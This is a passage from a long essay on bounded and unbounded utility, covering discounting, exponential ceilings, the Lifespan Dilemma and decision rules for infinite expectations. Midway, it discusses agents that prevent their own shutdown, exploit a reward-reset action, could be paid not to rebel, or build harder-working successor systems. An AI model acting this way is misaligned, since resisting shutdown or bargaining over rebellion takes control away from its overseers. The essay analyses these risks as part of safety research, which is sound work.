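| Discount factor of 0.95 | 8.0 | 1.5 | Period 5 |
| Nothing counts after period 50 | 10 | 0 | Period 50 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 | All times tie |
| Ceiling on the total | 0.39 | 0.99 | No best time |

The agent's choice depends on the discount factor. If the factor is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the quick option is worth 9.6 and the slow one about 38. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the choice depends on the agent's age. A new agent strongly prefers the quick option, but for an agent facing the same choice in period 10,000, the slow option is worth nearly ten times as much.

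A steep discount can also have less effect than its designer intended. Kosoy considers an agent that values whole universes, discounts later times within each of them, and chooses its policy from its initial beliefs under the universal prior. For any program that computes a universe, a slightly longer program computes the same universe without its first n periods. The longer program needs about 2 log₂ n extra bits, so its prior probability is lower by a factor of only about n². For n equal to one million, that factor is 10¹², whereas a discount factor of 0.95 would reduce the weight by more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰. Utility remains bounded in each universe, but an agent that hardly values events a million periods from the start of one universe may therefore still care about them, because they happen at the start of another.

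**A finite horizon.** With a horizon of 60 periods the two options tie, and with any longer horizon the slow one wins. The agent ignores everything after the horizon, so with a horizon of 50 periods it would accept permanent ruin from period 51 for a small gain in period 50. Its designer can avoid this by moving the horizon forward as time passes. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) includes a function that sets, for each period, the last period the agent counts.

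If the horizon is always nine periods ahead, utility at each decision is at most 10 when rewards are at most 1. But an agent with a moving horizon does badly in the waiting example because it postpones the action for ever. In period 1 it plans to act in period 10, the last period within its horizon. In period 2 it plans to act in period 11, and so on.

The **long-run average** is 0 for both options, because it ignores any finite number of periods, as we saw with Li and Wakker's axioms. If the slow option led to good periods for ever, it would average 1 and rank higher. But starting the wait next period would be just as good as starting it now. This would be true in every period, so the agent could put off the wait for ever, as with Kosoy's button.

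**A ceiling on the total** ignores delay, so the slow option would win even after a million empty periods. Its weakness is that it bounds utility without making it continuous, and the waiting problem can arise even when every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose that waiting n periods earns n good periods afterwards. Under the ceiling, this is worth 1 − exp(−n/20), which always increases with n, so there is no best time to stop waiting. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead, the best wait is 14 periods.

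### The ceiling as a discount rate

Although the ceiling applies to the whole total, we can calculate it one period at a time. Let r be this period's reward and R the total of all later rewards. Write T for the constant that sets how quickly the ceiling takes effect, which was 20 in the table. The utility of the whole stream is

v = 1 − exp(−(r + R)/T) = 1 − exp(−r/T) × exp(−R/T).

The utility of the rest of the stream is v′ = 1 − exp(−R/T), so exp(−R/T) is 1 − v′. Substituting this gives

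v = (1 − exp(−r/T)) + exp(−r/T)v′.

This is a Koopmans equation with a discount factor of exp(−r/T), which depends on the reward received and not on the time passed. With T = 20, a good period multiplies the utility of the future by about 0.951, almost the same as a discount factor of 0.95. An empty period multiplies it by 1, so the slow option loses nothing by coming later.

The discount factor is 1 when r is 0, so no Lipschitz constant below 1 exists and the equation doesn't determine utility by itself. For a stream of zeros, it requires only that v = v′. Repeated substitution from a starting guess of 0 still gives the right answer, because each step adds one more period's reward to the total under the ceiling.

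Economists have long studied preferences of this form, in which consumption determines the discount rate, and call them Uzawa–Epstein preferences. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, characterise all preferences that are both recursive and monotone. An agent's preferences are monotone if it never chooses an action when another is better in every state of the world. Uzawa–Epstein preferences belong to this class, but several of Epstein and Zin's models do not.

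The equation also works under uncertainty. Since v is linear in v′, we can replace v′ with its average over the possible futures. The agent doesn't need to remember what it has already earned, either. If it has earned S so far, its utility is

(1 − exp(−S/T)) + exp(−S/T) × (1 − exp(−R/T)).

Past rewards change only the zero point and the unit of utility, and neither affects any choice between gambles. A policy that is best at the start therefore remains best in every later situation. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that this is not generally true of other risk measures.

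If rewards can be negative, exp(−r/T) can be greater than 1, and the exponential formula sets no lower bound on utility. An agent whose total could fall without limit would face the St. Petersburg problem again, with losses instead of prizes.

Combining the ceiling with ordinary discounting creates a different problem. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward in period 2 is multiplied by 0.95 before it enters the formula, which has the same effect as raising T from 20 to about 21.05. The effective T keeps rising in later periods, so the agent becomes more willing to take risks.

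Suppose that in every period it can choose between 10 for certain and an even chance of 30 or nothing. In period 1 the certain reward is worth 0.393 and the gamble 0.388. In period 2 they are worth 0.378 and 0.380, on the scale for that period. The gamble remains better in every later period, so the best plan is to take the certain reward once and then always gamble. An agent that started afresh with T = 20 each period would never gamble, so it would not carry out this plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the best policy uses one rule in the first period and another in all later ones.

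### Ceilings that require a running total

Most other ceilings make the agent's choices depend on its past. One example is total/(total + 20), which also starts at 0 and approaches 1. Offered the same choice between 10 for certain and an even chance of 30 or nothing, an agent that has earned nothing so far values the certain reward at 0.333 and the gamble at 0.300, so it takes the certain reward. After earning 80, it values them at 0.818 and 0.823, so it takes the gamble. The agent has to know its running total to choose correctly, even though the future is the same in both cases.

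The exponential is the only increasing ceiling that avoids this. Let f be an increasing function of the total, with f(0) = 0.

1. If past earnings S are to leave every choice unchanged, they may alter only the zero point and the unit. So f(S + x) = f(S) + a(S)f(x), for some positive number a(S).
2. We can swap S and x, because S + x is the same as x + S. This gives f(S) + a(S)f(x) = f(x) + a(x)f(S).
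3. Rearranging, (a(S) − 1)/f(S) equals (a(x) − 1)/f(x). This ratio must therefore be some constant k for all positive amounts.
4. If k is 0, then f(S + x) = f(S) + f(x). An increasing function with this property is linear, so it has no ceiling.
5. If k is not 0, then a(S) = 1 + kf(S), and step 1 gives a(S + x) = a(S)a(x). So a is an exponential function. For f to have a ceiling, a must decay, which makes f a multiple of 1 − exp(−S/T).

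*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves a corresponding result for planning over a fixed number of periods without discounting. Among expected utilities of the total reward, only the linear and exponential ones satisfy a Bellman equation that uses the environment's state alone. Even methods that track the whole probability distribution of future rewards add no others.

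An agent can use other functions if its state includes its running total, which Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stock. In one of their examples, each apple gives a reward of 1, and utility is the negative of the stock's distance from zero. An agent that starts with a stock of −3 collects three apples and stops, because a fourth would lower its utility. The same agent collects two if it starts with a stock of −2. They also trained one agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

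Their guarantees for endless discounted problems hold only if utility changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the total and discounting leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. The exponential ceiling fails the second condition, as the choice between 10 and the gamble shows. Other researchers have handled such functions by adding the current discount weight to the state as well, so that the agent tracks both its total and its age.

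### Bounded returns in practice

A theorem about the best policy doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will find that policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a bounded reward on agents that had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, each agent earned reward for relieving three artificial needs. This extra reward equalled the fall in the needs' combined level at each step. Over an episode these falls add up to the starting level minus the final one, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs.

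Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. The best policy uses this action once or twice and still reaches the goal. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75, the most an agent could earn without reaching it. But agents trained with a standard algorithm learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

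The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they did not become skilled at exploiting the reset. A penalty of 0.1 for each use restored the first task in every run. The result may not carry over to other agents, because the environments were small and had a last period, and only one learning algorithm was used. It does show that capping the reward from an exploit is not enough to make the exploit harmless during training.

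Agents that do find the best policy can still have a strong interest in making success more certain. Suppose an agent earns 1 per period with a discount factor of 0.95, and faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown after each period. Its expected utility is about 16.8, compared with 20 if it were sure to continue. The bound means the agent can gain at most 3.2 by preventing shutdown, but it will still do so if it loses no reward by doing so. Similarly, an agent whose utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure still gains by raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

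Under the exponential ceiling, past rewards don't affect an agent's choices, so after a million good periods it protects its future exactly as it did in the first. But if the ceiling becomes flat at a total of 20, an agent certain of having reached 20 has nothing more to gain. If it is at all unsure of the count, it can still gain by checking or by earning a little extra. The apple collector would avoid the extra apple, but it too could gain from a more accurate count.

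A bound has more effect when the agent must risk something it already has to raise its chance of a large gain. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that additional resources matter less and less to them. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have goals its developers didn't want, they might be able to pay it not to rebel. With the exponential ceiling and T = 20, a guaranteed payment of 60 has a utility of 0.95, and no amount of resources has a utility above 1. If failure leaves the agent with nothing, rebellion is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95%. With linear utility, a large enough prize would justify rebellion at any positive chance of success.

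The payment has to be credible, and the system must face a real risk of failure. Carl Shulman had earlier argued that risk aversion would favour cooperation over conflict, except in a system that was very confident of winning. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises another problem. An AI system that stops at "good enough" might find that the easiest way to finish its task is to build a second system that works much harder, and a ceiling on the first system's utility would not limit the second's.

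## What a bounded agent gives up

Suppose an agent assigns a life of n years a utility of 1 − exp(−n/100), which rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1. A guaranteed 1,000 years has a utility of 0.99995. A 99.99% chance of a billion years, with immediate death otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.9999, so the agent chooses the guaranteed 1,000 years. It would also turn down a 99.99% chance of any longer life, because no life has a utility above 1.

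Wherever the bound is set, there are guaranteed lives that the agent will not risk for a longer one, however long, even if the risk is tiny. Let B be the least upper bound on the utility of a life, with immediate death worth 0, and let q be any probability below 1. Some lives have utilities as close to B as we like, so at least one is worth more than qB. A gamble that gives a longer life with probability q and immediate death otherwise is worth at most qB, so the agent prefers the guaranteed life.

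With any bounded utility function, the agent will refuse to exchange a long enough guaranteed life for a given chance of a longer one, however long. The choice of function only changes how long the guaranteed life must be, and the table shows this length for three functions at each given chance.

| Chance of the longer life | 1 − exp(−years/100) | 1 − exp(−years/1,000,000) | years/(years + 100) |
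|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 years | 693,000 years | 100 years |
| 99% | 461 years | 4.6 million years | 9,900 years |
| 99.99% | 921 years | 9.2 million years | 1 million years |
| 99.9999% | 1,382 years | 13.8 million years | 100 million years |

Some of these refusals seem sensible. Someone sure of another 70 years might well decline to risk them on a coin toss for a longer life. The refusal at the bottom of the second column is harder to accept, because people take a one-in-a-million risk of death to make a long car journey, and this agent won't take it for a billion extra years.

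### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. Each later trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

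An agent with the utility function 1 − exp(−years/100) stops after three trades, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. If we replace the 100 with a billion, it stops after ten trades. An agent with logarithmic utility stops after about a thousand trades, with a 37% chance of survival. But the devil can keep that agent trading by making the prizes grow faster, as Menger did.

Beckstead and Thomas use the story to define two properties of a ranking of gambles:

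- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is some finite payoff and some slight drop for which no finite increase in the payoff can compensate.
- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is a larger finite payoff that is better at that probability than the first payoff is for certain.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that every ranking must be timid, reckless or intransitive. If a ranking isn't timid, a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Finitely many slight drops lead from a guaranteed payoff to a gamble with any probability above zero, however small, and each gamble on the way is better than the one before. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, which makes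 the ranking reckless.

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't. But the argument doesn't depend on expected utility. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent replaces each probability p with a smaller weight r(p), so a chance p of a payoff y is worth r(p)u(y), which still grows without limit if u does. So this kind of caution doesn't prevent recklessness unless utility is also bounded.

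### The Lifespan Dilemma

Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a similar chain of offers in *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), which builds on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility. A customer starts with an 80% chance of living 10 to the power of ten billion years, and otherwise dies within the hour. For a penny, a salesman will lower the chance to 79.99992% and raise the lifespan to 10 to the power of its old value. This is a good deal even for someone with logarithmic utility, since the logarithm of the lifespan rises from ten billion to 10 to the power of ten billion.

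The later trades are free, and the customer accepts about 2.3 billion of them, which reduces the chance of surviving the hour to one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The salesman then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, and the customer pays.

Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him, but he had firmly rejected bounded utility elsewhere, arguing that the utility function is "not up for grabs". He meant that a theorem about rational choice gives nobody a reason to want different things. He called a bound a hack that implements the wrong morality, because an agent with bounded utility will at some point prefer a 50% chance of a huge amount of fun to a 49.99% chance of incomparably more.

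One of Yudkowsky's examples does not imply that his utility is unbounded, although he thought it did. He said there was no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. Suppose an agent values every finite life at less than 1 and an endless life at 2, as in Kosoy's example of a utility function that jumps at the limit. The first option is then worth at most 0.800001 and the second at least 1.6, so this agent has the same preference as Yudkowsky even though its utility is bounded.

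Paul Christiano, who published the proofs that unbounded utility makes a gamble better than itself, replied that our intuitions about the utility function are open to revision even if the function isn't. If an intuition about how much we value long lives contradicts strong intuitions about how to choose, the contradiction is evidence against the intuition about long lives.

Direct intuitions also favour a bound. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1977 that unbounded utility would have us stake a long and happy life on a tiny chance of something better. *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* lists him among several authors, including Menger and Paul Samuelson, who required utility to be bounded.

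No bound on utility can fully satisfy both Aumann and Yudkowsky. Suppose utility is 1 − exp(−years/T), and the agent can exchange a guaranteed century for a chance of an immensely long life. If T is 100, it accepts only if the chance is above 63%. If T is 10,000, a chance of about 1% is enough, and if T is 10²⁰, a chance of one in 10¹⁸ is enough. An agent with the largest T accepts nearly all the early trades that seem obviously good, but it also stakes its century on odds that Aumann would surely have called minute. A bound prevents the agent from accepting arbitrarily small odds, but the smallest odds it accepts may still be absurdly small.

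A commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* suggests refusing some step arbitrarily, because human motives were never guaranteed to be consistent. An agent with a bounded utility function will refuse some step, but somebody still has to choose the function, and there is no obvious reason to stop at a life of 921 years.

### Going round in circles, or chasing infinity

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity and refer readers to the philosopher Larry Temkin for a full discussion. They aren't inclined to give it up, but they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more sympathetic to the idea. Yudkowsky's salesman shows how giving up transitivity can lose someone money. A person who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, will pay for each trade until they hold the first ticket again, and the salesman can then repeat the cycle.

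Recklessness leads to gambles that, like the St. Petersburg gamble, are better than every one of their outcomes, even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. The prizes only have to grow fast enough that a 1/2ⁿ chance of the nth prize is always better than getting the previous prize for certain. Buchak's theory therefore has the same problem if its utilities are unbounded.

A reckless agent that considers infinite payoffs possible also becomes obsessed with them. Suppose it prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite life to a guaranteed century. It should like the same chance of an endless life at least as much, so it should prefer that to the century too. The same reasoning applies to any other probability and finite life, so the agent prefers any chance of an endless life, however small, to any guaranteed finite life.

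Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly sure that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff, and that they are right. They can build a utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably put almost all their resources into the search, and continue as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible.

The effect on present choices might be small, because a flourishing civilisation is good in finite terms and is also more likely to find an infinite payoff if one exists. But the reasons for those choices would be strange. The main reason to avoid smoking might be the hope of surviving until someone discovers how to live for ever, and the awfulness of lung cancer might be only a minor reason.

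### Small losses in unlikely cases

A defender of timidity might say that a slight drop in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss, so it isn't surprising that nothing makes up for it. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid ranking might hold that no 9.9% chance of saving more lives is better than this, however many more. They break the change into small steps:

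1. Divide the winning tickets into two groups, one with a 9.9% chance of being drawn and the other with a 0.1% chance. At first, a ticket from either group saves 1,000 lives.
2. Change the raffle so that the likelier group saves 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. This seems much better.
3. Repeat the change, multiplying the first number by ten and subtracting one from the second. The raffle now saves 100,000 lives or 998.
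4. After 1,000 changes, the unlikely group saves nobody. The raffle is now a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and by transitivity it is better than the original.

So an agent with the timid ranking must reject one of the changes. An agent with utility 1 − exp(−lives/100) accepts the first and rejects the second. It won't save 90,000 more people in one case if this means saving one fewer in a case 99 times less likely. An agent with a higher ceiling refuses later, but in the same way.

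Bounded utility can also make an agent extremely cautious at ordinary odds. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of ten billion happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the agent chooses the first gamble.

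A ceiling also doesn't stop an agent from chasing unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. The inhabitants must choose between modestly benefiting everyone alive if the histories are right and modestly benefiting only a few people if the conspiracy was real. If the histories are right, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The best choice for a bounded agent may therefore be the action that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real.

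A lower bound is at least as hard to defend. Suppose n years of suffering have utility −(1 − exp(−n/100)). The agent then prefers a gamble with a 99.99% chance of a billion years of suffering and a 0.01% chance of none to a guaranteed 1,000 years. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Someone might therefore reject a lower bound but accept an upper one, and would then face the St. Petersburg problem with losses.

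### Lives that no choice can affect

The utopia's choice depends on events long ago that its inhabitants can't change. Many people think such events should be irrelevant. Derek Parfit argued against maximising average welfare on the ground that research into ancient Egypt can't bear on whether to have children. The simplest form of this principle, called separability, is that adding the same fixed total of welfare to both options shouldn't change their ranking.

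The proof that only linear and exponential functions make past rewards irrelevant applies to distant welfare too, and it still works if totals can be negative. But if totals can be any number, none of these functions is bounded on both sides. Linear utility has no limit in either direction. With an exponential, each extra unit of welfare adds a fixed multiple of what the unit before it added. If that multiple is less than 1, the gains shrink as the total rises, so utility has a ceiling, but each unit lost lowers utility by more than the last, so it has no floor. If the multiple is more than 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling.

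An exponential utility function with no lower bound can make an agent extremely risk-averse. With utility 1 − exp(−total/20), the agent prefers a guaranteed total of −200 to a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of −500 and a total of 0 otherwise.

A function bounded above and below, such as total/(|total| + 20), makes present choices depend on distant or past welfare, just as total/(total + 20) made them depend on past earnings. If everything else in history sums to 0, the agent again prefers a certain gain of 10 to an even chance of 30 or nothing. If historians then discover enough ancient misery to bring the sum to −80, the certain gain scores −0.778 and the gamble −0.757, so the agent gambles.

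The conflict disappears if totals can't be negative. The function 1 − exp(−total/20) then stays between 0 and 1, and a fixed sum elsewhere never changes a choice. (The same property let an agent apply this ceiling one period at a time.) Any other fixed floor under the total would also work. But anyone who relies on this solution must be certain that suffering can't push the total below the floor, and no such floor exists if there is no limit on how many people can suffer.

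Even with a floor, the exponential ignores distant welfare only if that welfare is known or is independent of what happens here. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas describe, it is neither. Suppose a distant galaxy has a 50% chance of containing n lives, enough to bring utility to within 10⁻¹³ of its ceiling of 1. We can't affect those lives, but we can choose between two projects:

- The small project creates n lives here with a chance of one in two trillion, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty.
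- The large project creates at least a trillion times as many lives with a chance of 50%, and succeeds exactly when the distant galaxy is inhabited.

The small project adds about 5 × 10⁻¹³ to expected utility. The large one adds at most 0.5 × 10⁻¹³, because when it succeeds, utility is already almost at its bound. The agent therefore prefers the small project, although the large one would create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. An agent with linear utility would prefer the large project, whatever the distant galaxy contains.

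But unbounded views have trouble with separability too. Russell (2021) examines this argument from distant lives in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* and shows that full separability is inconsistent with two other principles that most defenders of unbounded utility accept. One, stochastic dominance, favours an option if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value. The other is that a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. The inconsistency comes from gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which have infinitely many possible outcomes, so restricting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids it. This is only a partial reply for the bounded agent, who can violate separability even in a gamble on a single coin toss.

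### How far away is the ceiling?

Defenders of a bound can point out that every alternative also has implausible consequences. An intransitive agent will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, and an unbounded one must either leave some gambles unranked or give up a principle such as countable dominance. Beckstead and Thomas offer no solution to their paradox, but they regard the conflict with dominance as a serious objection to recklessness. They also suggest, in defence of recklessness, that our intuitions about enormous payoffs may be unreliable. This also helps the case for timidity if the bound is high enough, because the strangest refusals then involve payoffs that nobody can imagine.

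Real choices may also involve utilities far below the bound. With utility 1 − exp(−years/10²⁰), the value of gaining ten billion years of life differs from its linear approximation by less than one part in ten billion. An agent with this utility would make almost the same decisions about medicine or savings as one with linear utility. It would refuse a 99.99% chance of a longer life, however long, only if it already had more than 9 × 10²⁰ years.

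This reply is less convincing if the ceiling applies to the welfare of the whole universe. If there are enough good lives elsewhere, even a choice that involves only a few lives can be made close to the ceiling. The exponential form avoids this problem when the total welfare elsewhere is known. One could also count only the difference a choice makes, or only its future effects, but Beckstead and Thomas point to work that raises problems for both proposals.

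Someone who finds bounded utility most plausible may still have to act as if utility were unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who maximises expected utility but is unsure which theory of value is correct. This person prefers one option to another if every theory they take seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. The sum has no upper bound if any of those functions has none.

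For example, suppose a person gives a weight of 0.999 to a theory that values a life at 1 − exp(−years/100) and a weight of 0.001 to one that values it at years/100. A guaranteed 1,000 years is then worth about 1.01, and a 99.99% chance of a billion years is worth about 10,000, so the person accepts a gamble they would refuse under the bounded theory alone. They could avoid this by following only the theory they think most likely, but they would then have to ignore every other theory, even when the most likely one ranks the options equally.

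## Decision rules that keep utility unbounded

Expected utility gives little guidance to an agent that rejects a bound, because it can't tell one infinite expectation from another. Several philosophers have proposed rules that can. We can test them on three options, where one good period is worth 1 and nothing is discounted:

- **The gamble** is the St. Petersburg gamble, with a 1/2ⁿ chance of 2ⁿ good periods.
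- **The raised gamble** adds one good period to every prize.
- **The half chance** gives the gamble if a separate coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing.

The raised gamble is obviously the best of these and the half chance the worst, but all three have infinite expected utility.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. The table shows these chances for the three options.

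| Good periods | Gamble | Raised gamble | Half chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| At least 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| At least 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| At least 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| At least 9 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The pattern continues, so the raised gamble dominates the gamble, which dominates the half chance. This holds whether or not the options use the same coin. The rule uses only the order of the outcomes, so replacing utility with its arctangent wouldn't change the result.

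But the rule can't compare the gamble with three good periods for certain, because the sure option is more likely to reach three and the gamble is more likely to reach four. Nor can it compare one good period for certain with a 1% chance of 1,000. An agent that follows only this rule may therefore be timid or reckless.

Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that the rule settles many more choices once we include uncertainty about everything the agent can't affect. Suppose the agent cares about the total value of the world. Suppose also that the value of the part it can't affect has a probability density that is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e for every 1,000 units in either direction, whatever the agent does.

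The 1% chance of 1,000 dominates the sure good period because it makes the world's total less likely to fall below any given level. For a very low level, such as −10,000, the sure period multiplies this probability by exp(−1/1,000), or about 0.999, while the gamble multiplies it by 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(−1), or about 0.994. Very low levels are the hardest test for the gamble, and it also does better at every higher level.

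With this background, a gamble between non-negative prizes dominates a sure gain exactly when the gamble has the higher expected value of 1 − exp(−gain/1,000). This is the exponential ceiling from the discussion of bounded optimisers, with T = 1,000. So an agent with unbounded utility must take every gamble that a bounded agent with this ceiling would prefer to a sure gain. The rule allows it to take other gambles but doesn't require it to.

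A chance at a prize can dominate a sure good period here only if the chance is at least about one in a thousand, so a one-in-a-million chance never does, however large the prize. The St. Petersburg gamble dominates any sure prize up to about 10 good periods. If the background is a thousand times wider, that limit rises to only about 20. No background makes the gamble dominate every sure prize, because a large enough sure prize is always more likely than the gamble to lift the total above some level.

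*Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* connects the argument to the choice between speculative research and safer projects. But the argument depends heavily on how quickly the background probabilities fall as totals become more extreme, and nobody has much evidence about that. If these probabilities follow a normal distribution, however wide, no gamble with a chance of yielding nothing dominates a sure gain, because even a small sure gain removes nearly all of the probability of ending up below a very low total. The argument also doesn't help an agent that cares only about the difference it makes.

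### A complete ranking without the countable principle

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, combines stochastic dominance with more of the standard theory. Goodsell later published the central chapter as *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Its axioms are:

- The agent ranks all gambles completely and transitively.
- Any assignment of outcomes to sequences of coin tosses counts as a gamble.
- Savage's sure-thing principle holds for finitely many events.
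- A gamble that stochastically dominates another is better.
- Every outcome has a finite utility, and every real number is the utility of some outcome.

These axioms imply that gambles with finitely many outcomes are ranked by expected utility. They also imply that the St. Petersburg gamble and the half chance are better than every sure prize, because each dominates its own capped versions, whose expected utilities grow without limit as the cap rises. Fishburn and Wakker kept utility unbounded by leaving such gambles out of the ranking, but Goodsell includes them all.

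Goodsell gives up the countable sure-thing principle instead. Suppose two St. Petersburg tickets use the same coin, but the second ticket starts counting from the second toss. If the second ticket pays 2ⁿ, the first toss decides whether the first ticket pays 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹. These average 2ⁿ + 1, so the first ticket looks better by 1 whatever the second one pays. But both tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so under stochastic dominance they are equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject that last step. Goodsell thinks this is worse than giving up the countable principle, since it means something other than prizes and their probabilities matters.

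To show that the axioms are consistent, Goodsell caps all gains and losses, calculates expected utilities, and then raises the cap. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every cap above some level.

| Cap on prizes | Gamble | Raised gamble | Half chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 11 | 11.998 | 5.5 |
| 2²⁰ | 21 | 21.999998 | 10.5 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 101 | just under 102 | 50.5 |

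This method leaves a pair of options unranked if the higher-ranked option keeps changing as the cap rises. Goodsell completes the ranking with an ultrafilter, a device that determines which option in every such pair ranks higher without creating a contradiction.

This partly answers Wakker, who knew of no sensible complete ranking of gambles with infinite or undefined expectations. Such a ranking exists, and it satisfies stochastic dominance, unlike Fishburn's strange example. But nobody can write it down, because Luc Lauwers showed that constructive mathematics can't supply a complete ranking of this kind (cited in Goodsell 2025, *Symmetries of Value*). An agent could follow the part of the ranking that comes from the caps, but it would have no procedure for filling in the rest.

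The axioms also leave some basic comparisons open. A gamble with a 1/2ⁿ chance of n good periods, for each positive whole number n, has an expected utility of 2. Its capped value is below 2 however high the cap, so on Goodsell's first construction it is worse than two good periods for certain. Another construction ignores differences that shrink to zero as the cap rises, so it treats the two as equal. Both constructions satisfy the axioms, so the axioms allow but do not require ranking gambles with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility.

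The value of a St. Petersburg gamble is even less settled when a fair coin decides whether the prize is a gain or a loss. We can make the gamble better than every sure outcome, worse than every sure outcome, or equal to any outcome we like by raising the caps on gains and losses at different rates.

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell proposes further axioms to close some of these gaps. Adding the same amount to every outcome of two gambles, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, should leave the gambles' order unchanged, and reversing gains and losses should reverse that order. These axioms are consistent with the others, and they make the gamble with equal chances of a gain or a loss worth 0. They also make the raised gamble exactly 1 better than the original, in the sense that an even chance of the raised gamble or nothing is as good as an even chance of the original gamble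 or one good period.

They can even give a value to a gamble that pays (−2)ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for each n ≥ 1, whose expected utility would be the series −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which doesn't converge. This gamble is an even chance of either −2 or the same gamble with its prizes multiplied by −2. If its value is v, then v = ½(−2) + ½(−2v), so v = −1/2.

The same calculation fails for the St. Petersburg gamble, which gives an even chance of 2 or of the same gamble with doubled prizes. If doubling the prizes doubled the gamble's value V, then V would equal 1 + V. So we can't require both that doubling a gamble's prizes doubles its value and that a half chance of a gamble has half its value, at least if gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good. This is true even if we allow infinite values, provided they obey ordinary arithmetic.

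### Infinite values that differ

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers as values. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of real numbers, and two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. For every other set, exactly one of the set and its complement must be large, and there are many consistent ways to choose which.

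The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal that its running totals represent. A stream worth 1 in every period has running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls their hyperreal ω. If every period is worth 2, the stream is worth 2ω. If the first period is worth 0 and every later period is worth 1, the running totals are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the stream is worth ω − 1. A stream worth 1 in every second period and 0 in the others is worth about ω/2. The ordinary sum gives all four streams the same infinite total.

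These values satisfy strong Pareto, and rearranging finitely many periods never changes them. Basu and Mitra proved that no real-valued utility function over all streams has both properties, but their proof doesn't apply to hyperreals. If we accept only the comparisons that hold for every choice of large sets, one stream is better than another exactly when its running total is higher from some period onwards. This leaves some streams unranked. Fixing a particular choice of large sets ranks them all, but nobody can fully specify such a choice.

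The Koopmans equation for undiscounted sums no longer holds. The all-good stream is the same after its first period as it was from the start, so the equation would require ω = 1 + ω. Delay also matters slightly, since putting an empty period in front of this stream lowers its value by 1. Ord accepts this because replacing the first good period with an empty one gives the same result, and strong Pareto counts that as a loss.

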